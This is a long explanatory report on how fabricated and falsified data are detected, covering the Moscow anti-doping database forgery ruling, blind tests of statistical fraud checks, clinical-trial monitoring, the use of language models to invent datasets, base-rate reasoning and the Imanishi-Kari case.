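The ratio compares testosterone with epitestosterone, a related substance in urine. Taking testosterone raises the ratio, and the first athlete's new figure was below the threshold for further investigation. Furosemide is a banned drug that increases urine production and can hide other drugs.

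RUSADA maintained that nothing the administrator did had changed any test results from the relevant period, but the panel said that neither RUSADA nor its experts had effectively challenged these three examples. The examples are particularly strong evidence because both backups came from the laboratory's own server, so they do not depend on the whistleblower.

### The forged messages

Laboratory staff could also send each other messages through the LIMS. In August 2019, the Russian sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, told WADA that some of these messages showed Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, extorting money from athletes by threatening to manipulate their results. If so, the pair might have invented the suspicious results in the 2015 copy.

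His letter led WADA's experts to compare the messages in the two copies. Three messages had different content, ten appeared only in the 2019 copy, and 25 appeared only in the 2015 copy. The missing 25 incriminated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of sample reception, who had testified against Rodchenkov's claims in other cases. In one of these messages, he told a colleague what time of receipt should be written on a sample's custody record.

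Message 309, dated 2 July 2013, is one of the three that changed. The experts found five records of it:

| Record | Time | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 copy, message table | 10:55:09 | Kudryavtsev to Sobolevsky | "Tim, we will soon be giving it" |
| 2015 copy, user log | 10:55:09 | Kudryavtsev to Sobolevsky | The same |
| 2019 copy, message table | 11:05:13 | Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov | A proposal to tell Kudryavtsev about "our scheme" |
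| Carved message table | 11:05:13 | Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov | The same proposal |
| Carved user log | Not available | To Sobolevsky | "Tim, we will soon be giving it" |

In the longer version, Sobolevsky complains that Kudryavtsev will not hand over portions of samples without a request. He suggests telling Kudryavtsev that they are making samples look dirty and that athletes and their trainers are paying them bonuses.

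The carved user log is the most important of the five records because it came from the Moscow disk, not the whistleblower, and preserved the original text. The 2019 copy no longer had log entries for these messages.

RUSADA replied that the messages were identical in every database on the server, including the carved ones. The carved message table does match the 2019 copy, but it would be expected to match if it had been saved after the forgery. Dmitry Kovalev, one of the Russian forensic experts, accepted under questioning by WADA's lawyers that the match did not extend to the deleted records on which WADA relied.

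The database numbered messages in sequence, so a forged timestamp could put a message out of order. Message 309 was originally sent at 10:55:09 and message 311 at 10:59:06, so message 310 should fall between them. But the forged version of message 309 is dated 11:05:13, which would place it after message 310. WADA's experts found no such breaks among the unaltered messages. The same kind of check can expose a backdated chromatograph run.

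According to the award, all three altered messages were out of order. However, the award gives message 217 the same time in both versions, so changing its text could not have moved it. Checking the order seems to work as a test only for messages 309 and 311.

In translation, the original message 309 has seven words and the forged one has more than 80. The longer text did not fit in the space the database had used for the original, so the software stored it in two pieces. WADA's experts found such splits only where an altered message was longer than the original. A split shows that somebody lengthened a message after the database had stored it, but not who did so.

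The experts used the order and times in which the database had written and deleted records to conclude that somebody had altered the messages between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019. The Russian Investigative Committee, a federal police agency, controlled the laboratory at the time.

### Could anyone trust the 2015 copy?

RUSADA's computer expert, Paul Wang, argued that WADA had based its whole analysis on an unverified copy. WADA had no documents showing who had handled the copy before WADA received it, or how the whistleblower had made it. RUSADA received only a reconstruction, in February 2020, because WADA withheld some files to protect a confidential witness. Wang also said that a proper analysis of all the data would take 1,200 person-days, far more than the timetable allowed.

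These were reasonable objections. If WADA's case had consisted only of differences between the two copies, RUSADA would have had no good way to test it.

The panel avoided the problem by starting with evidence from Moscow. It found that the undisputed activities on the servers, together with the carved files, were enough to prove that the data were not authentic. The carved files also proved that somebody had altered the three messages. The panel used the 2015 copy only after that, to decide whether somebody had also inserted ten messages and deleted 25. It noted that WADA had received the copy in October 2017. That was more than a year before the alterations.

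WADA's lawyer asked Wang how messages from the 2015 copy could have got into the deleted space of the Moscow database if they were not genuine. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have planted them. The panel's president replied that nobody had offered evidence of this, and Wang could think of no other explanation. The last recorded remote access to the laboratory's systems was on 9 June 2016, and the Investigative Committee secured the building soon afterwards.

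The match between the 2015 copy and the carved files shows that the copy reproduced what the laboratory's database had once contained, though not that every entry was true when first made. But RUSADA's obligation was to deliver authentic data, and the match was enough to judge whether it had.

### Testing the innocent explanations

RUSADA accepted that Mochalov had carried out the activities on the servers, so the dispute was about his reasons for them. Several of those reasons could be checked against the disks.

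Russian experts said he had deleted the 450 backups to make room on the disk. WADA's experts calculated that about 93% of the disk was already free. The Russian side also said he had first copied the backups to his work computer. According to WADA, a copy of that computer's disk contained no trace of them.

Mochalov described the January deletions as routine maintenance. That should have left traces of similar deletions from earlier years on the disks, but WADA's experts found none. Also, 79% of the deleted files dated from 2008 to 2017, and a regular clean-up would probably have removed many of them sooner.

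He said he had set back the clock because the system was malfunctioning, and that a previous administrator had told him to do this. But RUSADA itself had filed a report by Kaspersky, a computer security company, which found no signs of instability in the databases from December 2018 to January 2019.

Mochalov also said that he had accidentally overwritten a database on 22 December and later restored one from a backup made the day before. WADA found it implausible that he had waited until 8 January to restore it and told nobody. WADA had asked for the disks on which he supposedly kept this backup, but the backup was not in the data it received. Another explanation was that the zeros came from a test of the disk's speed. WADA answered that this did not explain why he had used a command that made deleted data unrecoverable.

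The panel did not discuss each of these points separately, but it rejected Mochalov's account. It gave his statement very little weight because WADA's lawyers could not question him. Just before the hearing, the panel was told that he had severe pneumonia, but it received no medical evidence. Kovalev and his colleague Yuri Silaev could not make up for his absence, because their account of his reasons came from Mochalov himself.

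The panel considered his silence enough on its own to reject his explanations. WADA had stressed in its letters that the data must remain intact, so an administrator making large changes for good reasons would have recorded them and told WADA. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the disks. Someone who had damaged the database by accident might also keep quiet, but neither an accident nor maintenance would rewrite a colleague's message and change its sender.

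In October 2019, after WADA had raised these problems, the Russian side supplied more data, including supposed database backups from Mochalov's computer. WADA's experts concluded that somebody had fabricated these backups and altered the new data as late as the days before delivery. The backups also contained the forged messages. RUSADA did not rely on the new data at the hearing, and the panel called their authenticity dubious.

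### What remained unproved

The evidence did not fully support some of WADA's allegations. The second LIMS disk contained only zeros, and WADA's compliance committee thought the disk had probably held valuable data. RUSADA pointed out that WADA's own experts had found too few traces to explain how the zeros got there. The panel found that somebody had formatted the disk, but made no finding about what had been on it.

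RUSADA also noted that the experts had no forensic way to tell whether somebody had manipulated an instrument's raw data file. Its witnesses claimed that such files could not be manipulated, but an inability to detect changes does not support that claim. Without a way to detect them, investigators could show tampering more readily in the database than in the raw data.

The panel did not identify who had ordered the changes. It wrote that they were made "apparently by or at the request of the Russian authorities", partly because the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of making the changes, and RUSADA's director general had written in September 2019, "we were betrayed". Under the rules, however, RUSADA was responsible for procuring authentic data even if somebody else had tampered with them.

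### The ruling and afterwards

On 17 December 2020, the panel found RUSADA non-compliant. WADA only had to show that this was more likely than not, but the panel said the evidence also met the stricter standard of proof in Swiss law.

WADA had asked for four years of restrictions, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel imposed two, ending in December 2022 (*Operative Part of the CAS Award 2020/O/6689 WADA v/ RUSADA*). The restrictions covered the Olympic and Paralympic Games and world championships, but not the Youth Olympics or other multi-sport events that WADA had wanted to include. Russian athletes could still compete as neutrals, with limited use of the national colours and the name "Russia".

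WADA (2021) welcomed the findings on the data but complained that the panel had not fully explained why it reduced the restrictions. The panel chose a shorter period because it considered that proportionate, not because it doubted the forensic evidence. It agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious".

RUSADA (2021) called the findings of manipulation flawed and one-sided, but said that it would not challenge the award.

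The data have also mattered in cases against individual athletes. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024) describes both copies of the database. WADA had selected 298 athletes' cases for further investigation, and in April 2019 it received 2,262 stored samples from Moscow and could have some of them re-tested. But the deletions affected thousands of samples, and the court concluded that nobody would ever know how many cheating athletes or officials had escaped detection.

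## How well do the methods work when the truth is known?

Famous cases such as the Moscow database include only the frauds somebody caught, so researchers cannot use them to measure how many forgers a check would miss or how many honest people it would flag. Instead, they have planted false data among genuine data or retested suspects under supervision.

### Psychologists who faked data on request

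For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink and colleagues paid researchers to fabricate results that would escape detection, with a bonus for the three who did best. They compared the fabricated results with those from Many Labs, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same experiments. The laboratories had little to gain from cheating, so their data were probably genuine.

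In a study by Hartgerink and colleagues, 39 researchers invented averages and SDs for experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Hartgerink's team compared these with 36 genuine datasets and rated each check by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect check 1.

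A search for too many high p-values, which resembles the baseline checks on Sato's trials, scored 0.50 and 0.52. The size of the claimed effect was more useful, scoring about 0.75. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.89 in the fabricated data and 0.66 in the genuine data.

The test for SDs that are too alike, which Simonsohn used on Sanna's data, depends on an assumption about which SDs are comparable, and that assumption is easy to get wrong. The anchoring experiments asked about quantities as different as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States, so their SDs need not be alike. When Hartgerink and colleagues allowed for this, one version of the test scored 0.83 and flagged 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets but none of the genuine ones. When they treated all the SDs as comparable, the same version flagged all 75 datasets.

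In the other study, 28 researchers invented results for 25 individual participants in a Stroop task, where people name the colour of a printed word and are slower when the word names a different colour. There were 21 genuine datasets for comparison.

| Check on the Stroop data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Variation among participants' SDs | 1.00 |
| Size of the effect | 0.98 |
| Correlations between measures | 0.55 to 0.83 |
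| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| First digits | 0.02 to 0.55 |

The digit tests did no better than chance. The last-digit test flagged at most 2 of the 28 fabricated datasets, along with 2 of the 21 genuine ones. The first-digit test was misleading for average response times, because the fabricated averages fitted Benford's law better than the genuine ones, which fall in a narrow range.

The check on SDs separated the fabricated datasets from the genuine ones perfectly, but only because Hartgerink and colleagues could compare the two groups. At the usual 5% cut-off, every genuine dataset would have failed too. An investigator without genuine data from the same kind of experiment could not have used the check safely.

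Random number generators helped the forgers less than one might expect. In the Stroop study, 19 of the 28 researchers used one, and it made no consistent difference. In the anchoring study, the 11 who used one invented less conspicuous effects, which scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.80 for the rest. These groups were small, and the researchers chose for themselves whether to use a generator.

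### Retracted papers and their neighbours

People paid a small fee to fabricate data may behave differently from people who risk their careers by doing so. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) therefore compared 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabrication or falsification with 366 papers on similar subjects from the same journals and years.

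Effects were again larger in the retracted papers, where the median difference between experimental groups was 0.95 SDs, compared with 0.57 in the others. When Crone compared each retracted paper with its own controls, the retracted paper's effects were significantly larger in 19 of the 36 cases he could test.

GRIM, the test for impossible averages, did not distinguish the retracted papers from the controls. About 98% of the means passed in both groups. Minor errors in reported p-values were less common in the retracted papers (5.9% of statistical tests) than in the controls (9.3%). Crone suggests that fraudsters may check their reporting carefully to avoid suspicion.

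These results are less certain than those from planted data. Crone often had to estimate how many people were in each group, which weakens GRIM, and some of the controls may contain undetected fraud. The retracted papers also include work by Diederik Stapel, so they partly reflect the habits of one prolific forger. Large effects can also arise without fraud because journals prefer to publish striking results.

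Honest trials can also look odd because a treatment works. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (2026) tested a rule that flags a trial when outcomes vary much more in one group than the other, relative to their averages. In simulated honest trials of a diabetes treatment with no effect, the rule wrongly flagged about 7% of trials with 20 patients per group and fewer than 1% of those with 250. But when the treatment had a large effect and half the patients responded differently from the rest, the rule flagged about 31% of the small trials and 18% of the large ones.

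### Planted sites in clinical trials

In central statistical monitoring of a trial with many sites, analysts compare each site's data with data from all the other sites and look for unusual averages, correlations or variation.

*Using statistical techniques to detect fraud* (O'Kelly, 2004) describes an early blind test. Three doctors invented depression scores for patients at three sites, and the organisers mixed these with data from 18 genuine sites. A statistician, who did not know how many sites were false, found one of the three and wrongly accused one genuine site.

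A drug industry consortium later ran a larger test with data on chronic lung disease from 178 sites. Specialists in the disease invented data for 43 patients at seven sites. The analysts worked with the full dataset and smaller versions of it. The table also includes a stroke prevention trial with real fraud, discussed below.

| Data | False sites flagged | Other sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Depression scores | 1 of 3 | 1 of 18 |
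| Lung disease, smallest version | 3 of 7 | 8 of about 50 |
| Lung disease, all sites | 6 of 7 | 39 of 171 |
| Stroke prevention | 1 of 1 | 4 of 59 |

The analysts found six of the seven false sites in the full lung dataset, but only by flagging a quarter of all the sites.

In the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (1989–1995), one centre enrolled 438 patients. Most were real patients with the disease but never received the trial's drugs. van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017), in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure*, designed a method to catch such centres early using only baseline data. It applies seven analyses, each of which flags about 10% of centres, and a centre with at least three flags is considered suspect. If the seven analyses were independent, about 2.6% of honest centres would reach three flags by chance, or one or two in a trial of 60 centres.

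Van den Bor and colleagues ran the method repeatedly as a trial's data accumulated, and it identified the fraudulent centre in most runs. However, they demonstrated it on only this one trial with known fraud and called for tests on others.

Another team later ran 838 tests on each centre in the stroke trial without knowing where the fraud was. They flagged five of the 60 centres. The fraudulent centre ranked as the second most unusual, because its laboratory results and vital signs varied too little. The most unusual centre stood out because its patients were older and sicker. The team then reran the analysis on earlier versions of the data and found that they could have flagged the fraudulent centre with about a quarter of the final data.

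A method can perform better on the data used to build it than on new data. *Central statistical monitoring* (2013) describes five risk scores built from a trial in which 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. The scores had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.95. But the developers started with 52 possible warning signs and only nine centres with fabricated data, so some signs could have matched those centres by chance. They checked the scores on a second trial with no known fabrication, which could show that false alarms were rare but not that the scores would detect fabrication elsewhere.

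Commercial monitoring covers many more cases, but the truth is less certain. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (2025), employees of the monitoring company CluePoints report nearly 30,000 signals from 786 studies. Reviewers judged 32% of them to be real issues, which included sloppy work as well as fraud. They tended not to pursue low variation when the values looked plausible. But low variation in blood pressure was the signal at one site where further checks confirmed fraud, so some of the dismissed signals may also have been real issues.

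### Retesting Chicago's pupils

Chicago's schools gave suspects a chance to produce the same result again, which none of these trials did. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests, and described their method in *Rotten Apples* (2003).

The method combined two signs of cheating. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores that was not sustained the following year, as would happen if the pupils had not learned the material. The second was an unusual pattern of answers, such as many pupils in one class giving the same answers to the same run of questions. If each question has four options, two pupils who guess have a 1 in 4,096 chance of agreeing on six questions in a row. Pupils who know the material will also agree, so matching answers are more suspicious when the questions are hard and the same pupils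 have missed easier ones.

Requiring both signs makes it less likely that good teachers are wrongly flagged. Suppose 5% of honest classes have unusual gains and 5% have unusual answers. If the two are unrelated, only one honest class in 400 will have both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

In spring 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2003). Staff from outside the schools supervised new tests in more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the originals. Jacob and Levitt had chosen some classes because they suspected cheating, some because students had made large gains without suspicious answers, and some at random. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full grade level on average, while the other two groups largely kept their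 gains.

The retests are unusually good evidence, because Jacob and Levitt identified the suspect classes before anyone knew the new scores. Pupils may have tried less hard on the second test, but that would have lowered scores in every group. The retests are weaker evidence of how many cheating teachers the method missed, because few of the retested classes came from the random group.

### Pollution readings just below the limit

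In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit.

An analyst can look for this by counting readings in narrow bands on either side of a limit. The limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose auditors report 40 readings between 140 and 150 but 4 between 150 and 160. If a reading were equally likely to fall in either band, 40 or more of the 44 would fall in the lower band less than once in 100 million tries.

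Honest factories can also produce a cluster, because managers may save money by cleaning the smoke just enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues therefore sent independent technicians to measure the pollution again. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the particle limit, but the technicians found that 59% did.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 plants over two years. For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' readings to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were more accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

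### Datasets invented by language models

A language model can now invent a whole dataset in minutes. In 2023, Andrea Taloni and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 create records for 300 imaginary patients with an eye disease. The data supported a false claim that one kind of corneal transplant worked better than another. *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a news report in *Nature*, describes an examination of the file by Jack Wilkinson, who later led work on the INSPECT-SR tool, and his colleague Zewen Lu.

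The data showed several familiar signs of fabrication. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and many patients had names that did not match their recorded sex. Measurements before and after surgery were also unrelated, although people with poor sight before an operation should tend to see less well after it too. The eye-scan values, however, passed the digit check.

Newer language models can match averages closely. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026) gave three models summary statistics for hip-fracture patients and asked for matching records. The real patients averaged 85.6 years old (SD 7.6). Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced both figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 85.6 and 7.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 85.8 and 7.3. Less regular measures were harder to match. The real patients averaged 15.9 on a score of how well they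 managed everyday tasks at admission, but GPT-5.6 Sol's patients averaged 4.9.

All three models did substantially worse on relationships the prompt had not described, such as correlations between measures. Comparing correlations with those in genuine data therefore still seems promising. But the researchers tested whether the records were realistic, not whether an investigator could identify them as false. And a forger with genuine data could put its correlations in the prompt.

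Older checks such as GRIM are less useful when a model has produced a complete set of individual scores, because any average correctly calculated from those scores will pass GRIM. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect machine-made tables, points out that GRIM and similar tools were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. Detectors of machine-written prose can also become less accurate when a person edits the text or the subject changes.

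*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) reports that a model asked for voltage and current measurements produced realistic random noise and a strong correlation between voltage and current, even without guidance. It argues that investigators should instead check whether the data obey the physics of the experiment, because very many datasets can share the same statistics but only a tiny fraction of them could have come from a real measurement.

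## How often would screening accuse the innocent?

The number of false datasets largely determines how many of the laboratories a regulator questions will be honest. Unlike the organisers of a blind test, the regulator does not know this number.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 datasets, of which 20 are false. It runs a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The check flags 16 of the 20 false datasets and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged datasets, about 25%, are false.

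Bayes' rule gives the answer for any rates:

P(false, if flagged) = (b × s) / [b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. It is tempting to think that a specificity of 95% makes a flagged dataset 95% likely to be false. But specificity describes only honest datasets, and in this example there are 49 of those for every false one. With the same check, the share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate:

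| False datasets per 1,000 | False ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 140 | 112 | 43 | 72% |
| 440 | 352 | 28 | 93% |

Real checks can be less accurate than this one. The analysts who searched the full lung disease data for planted sites had a sensitivity of 86% but a specificity of only 77%. If 20 of 1,000 datasets were false, a check with those rates would flag about 17 of them along with 224 honest ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

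The regulator could run a second check on the 65 flagged datasets. If it has the same error rates, it will flag about 12.8 of the 16 false datasets and 2.5 of the 49 honest ones, so about 84% of the datasets flagged twice will be false. But the two checks together will miss about seven of the 20 false datasets, compared with four for the first check alone.

The 84% is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose both checks use final digits, and many of the 49 honest laboratories failed the first because they use coarse balances. Those laboratories will probably fail the second too. If 60% of the 49 do, about 29 honest datasets remain flagged, and only 30% of the flags are correct. Comparing the reported dates with the instrument's log would be a better second check, because a coarse balance does not affect dates.

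### Searching in many places

An analyst who makes many comparisons will find rare-looking results in honest data. An honest bioequivalence study with 24 volunteers and two blood-level curves per volunteer has 1,128 pairs of curves. If one pair in 1,000 reaches a certain degree of resemblance by chance, the study should contain about one such pair. If the pairs are treated as independent, about two thirds of honest studies of this size would contain at least one.

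The simplest remedy is to divide the false-alarm rate the regulator will accept by the number of comparisons. To limit false alarms to 5% of honest studies, it should flag a pair only if chance would produce such a close resemblance in fewer than about one in 22,600 pairs. This correction is valid even if the pairs are not independent, though it may then be stricter than necessary. A regulator that screens 500 honest studies this way could still flag up to 25 of them.

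Spreadsheets have even more places where a suspicious pattern can appear by chance. The spreadsheets of patient data that Carlisle examined for the journal *Anaesthesia* had a median of 49 columns. If an analyst searches each column for one pattern that appears by chance 1% of the time, about 39% of honest 49-column spreadsheets will contain it, assuming the columns are independent.

Analysts cannot make such a correction for the after-the-fact searches Kennedy warns about, because nobody can count the other oddities that would have attracted attention. They can instead look for the same pattern in data they have not yet examined, as Simonsohn did with Sanna's earlier paper.

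### How much research data is false?

Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys of scientists and collected older counts of detected misconduct. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, surveyed researchers in the Netherlands. Their figures and Carlisle's range from one in 100,000 to nearly one in two:

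| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases confirmed by the US government | Scientists | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the count |
| Retractions for misconduct in the PubMed library | Papers | 0.02% |
| FDA audits, 1977–1990 | Clinical investigators judged guilty of serious misconduct | 2% |
| Combined surveys | Scientists who admit to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once | 1.97% |
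| Dutch survey | Researchers who admit to fabrication or falsification in the past three years | 8.3% |
| Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* | Trials judged to contain false data | 14% |
| The same journal, trials with patient data | Trials judged to contain false data | 44% |

Counts of confirmed cases and retractions are low because they include only misconduct that somebody detected and proved. The FDA's audits found flaws in 10% to 20% of studies, but most of those did not lead to a finding of serious misconduct.

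Survey results depend on how researchers ask. Fanelli found lower rates in surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification" than in those that used milder terms such as "modification". The Dutch survey protected its respondents with a randomised response method. In one version of this method, each person secretly rolls a die and answers yes on a 1, no on a 6, and truthfully on any other number. An answer doesn't reveal whether the person committed misconduct, but researchers can calculate the overall rate. If 8.3% of people had committed misconduct, about 22% would answer yes.

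This protection may explain part of the gap between 2% and 8.3%. However, at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate, only about 21% of invited researchers responded, and they may differ from those who did not. The surveys also covered different places. The review *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2013) points out that none of Fanelli's surveys came from those countries.

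Fanelli also found that about 14% of scientists knew of a colleague who had falsified data. The share who falsify data could be lower, because several scientists can know of the same case. If one person in a department of 50 falsifies data and seven colleagues know, 14% of the department can report a case although only 2% committed misconduct.

Neither kind of survey measures the share of datasets that are falsified. If 8% of researchers each falsify one dataset in ten, and the rest falsify none, only 0.8% of datasets are falsified.

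### The trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*

Carlisle's figures count datasets, but he did not choose them at random. He assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and saw individual patients' data for 153. At first he asked for these data only when something about a trial worried him. From 2019 the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries that submitted many, including China, Egypt and India.

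He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with patient data (44%) but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). The 44% is probably too high for submissions as a whole, because he had selected many of those trials out of suspicion or by country of origin. He probably missed false data in some of the other trials, because he could see so little of their data. If his judgements were right, at least 14% of all submissions contained false data.

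He counted impossible values and incorrect calculations as "false" data, so the label did not always imply dishonesty. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors considered minor, unintentional errors. He judged 43 trials so badly flawed that he called them "zombies". *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials* (2023), a proposal for screening trials, misreports the results by giving the 44% as a rate for submitted trials in general and describing the zombies as entirely fabricated.

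Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, notes that nobody measured whether a second expert would have agreed with Carlisle, and that some of the anomalies may be chance. Carlisle may also have missed data faked by skilled forgers. He missed repeated sequences in one paper's spreadsheet until the fourth revision. The researchers who submitted the paper then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

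Ioannidis also applied the rates Carlisle found in each of the seven countries to all the trials registered there, and estimated that almost 90,000 of them were false. This estimate seems far too bold. The rate for Iran was based on four trials, three of them false, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. All the trials Carlisle examined also came from a single specialty.

Comparing countries is also difficult because Carlisle saw patient data for 56 of the 96 trials from mainland China but for only one of the 15 from the United Kingdom. People who search harder in one country will find more false data there, which then seems to justify searching there again. Carlisle acknowledged that his own bias might have influenced the comparison.

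His data also show that comparing treatment groups at baseline detects few trials with false data when used alone. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data had a combined baseline p-value below 0.01, so a check with that cut-off would have missed 84% of them. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* (2023) found that baseline data from back and neck trials did not suggest widespread failures of randomisation. This is reassuring about randomisation, but many of those trials could still contain false data that a baseline comparison would miss.

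Other reviewers exclude trials they do not trust, without deciding whether the data are false. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025), a study of how journals handle complaints, cites one screen that excluded 95 (25%) of 374 trials in Cochrane reviews and a guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome that excluded 45%. A regulator that used such a figure as its base rate for fabrication would be too confident that the trials it flagged were fabricated.

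A regulator could estimate its own base rate by thoroughly auditing a random sample of submissions. If it audited 200 and found four false, its estimate would be 2%, with a range of about 0.5% to 5%. For the check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, between 7% and 46% of flags would be correct.

### The Imanishi-Kari case

In 1986 the journal *Cell* published a study of antibodies in mice that carried a gene from another strain. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was responsible for most of the antibody tests. That year a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, Margot O'Toole, found notebook pages that she thought contradicted the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT found no misconduct. A later panel for the National Institutes of Health also found none, but said the paper needed corrections.

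A congressional subcommittee then asked the US Secret Service to examine the notebooks. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) concluded, partly from this examination and its own statistical analysis, that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. The government proposed to bar her from federal research funding for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed, and a panel of two board members and an independent scientist rejected every charge after a six-week hearing. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) explains the panel's reasons.

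James Mosimann, who had studied how people invent digits, analysed some of her data for ORI and concluded that they were fabricated. None of these data had appeared in the paper. The panel accepted that most of his calculations were accurate but found that ORI had not justified the null model behind them. It also found that the unquestioned datasets ORI used as controls were not comparable. Part of the analysis assumed randomness that, according to Mosimann's own published work, occurs only under certain experimental conditions. ORI's other statistician testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

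The Secret Service focused on when the records were made. MIT's radiation counters printed their results on paper tape, and Imanishi-Kari's notebook had greenish tapes on pages dated 1985. The examiners found no green tapes dated after January 1984 in other researchers' notebooks, and the ink on her tapes matched older ones. They concluded that the tapes had false dates.

The panel was not persuaded, because the examiners had only the notebooks that were still at MIT in 1989 or 1990. Many researchers had taken theirs with them or thrown away their tapes. The supplier recalled that green paper had disappeared around 1983 or 1984, so the laboratory could still have been using old rolls in 1985. The ink match was also weak evidence, because manufacturers might have used the same formula in hundreds of thousands of ribbons.

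The examiners also argued that she had written pages dated 1984 in 1986, after the paper came out. They pointed to matching pad paper and pen ink, and to faint impressions that writing on one sheet had left on another. But the laboratory could easily have used the same kinds of pads and pens for two years, and stacking loose sheets could produce the impressions. More importantly, Imanishi-Kari had never claimed that she wrote the pages in 1984. She kept tapes in folders and organised them months or years later, as several colleagues confirmed. A page written in 1986 could therefore hold genuine data from 1984.

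One examiner said that no single test proved fabrication but that together the tests supported that conclusion. The panel replied that individually insignificant tests do not necessarily become significant together. In principle, weak evidence can add up. If each of five independent signs is twice as likely in a forged notebook as in an honest one, together they multiply the odds of forgery by 32. But much of the Secret Service's evidence was unreliable because it depended on the same mistaken assumption, that the notebook was a chronological record made during the experiments.

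The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has had more success when physical evidence supported the digit analysis. Its *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* describes a researcher whose suspect radiation counts had uneven final digits. A different rounding habit could explain the digits, but the radioactive spots were still on the experimental sheets, and the researcher would have had to cut them out to count them.

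The appeals panel acknowledged that no hearing can completely rule out wrongdoing. Goodman's *Multiple Investigations* reports that Tufts later appointed Imanishi-Kari an associate professor. Her case was unusual. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI annual report 1996* lists 49 misconduct cases closed that year, of which 17 ended in findings or administrative actions and only one was overturned on appeal.

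### A fairer procedure

How certain a regulator needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a dataset is false, H the harm of acting against an honest laboratory, and M the harm of leaving false data alone. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − p) × H is smaller than p × M, which means when

p > H / (H + M)

Asking an honest laboratory for its raw data does little harm. If it does one twentieth as much harm as missing false data, the request is justified when the probability that the data are false exceeds about 5%. A single flag that is right 25% of the time is therefore enough. If wrongly banning a laboratory does nine times as much harm as missing false data, a ban requires a probability above 90%, so two independent flags that together are right 84% of the time would not justify one.

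In the United States, a finding of research misconduct requires that the allegation be more likely true than not, whether the penalty is mild or severe. This standard corresponds to treating punishing an innocent person and clearing a guilty one as equally harmful. A standard that rises with the penalty seems fairer, but it would let more guilty people keep their jobs. A regulator can limit the resulting danger to the public by rejecting unreliable data without punishing anyone, as the FDA did when it required drug companies to repeat studies at other laboratories.

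A staged procedure could work like this:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| One result beyond a threshold set in advance | Look for innocent causes and run a different kind of check |
| Two or more unlike signals | Request raw data, logs and an explanation |
| Raw data contradict the report, or the laboratory cannot support it | Reject the data or require a new test |
| Strong evidence of who acted and with what intent, tested at a hearing | Impose a fine or ban |

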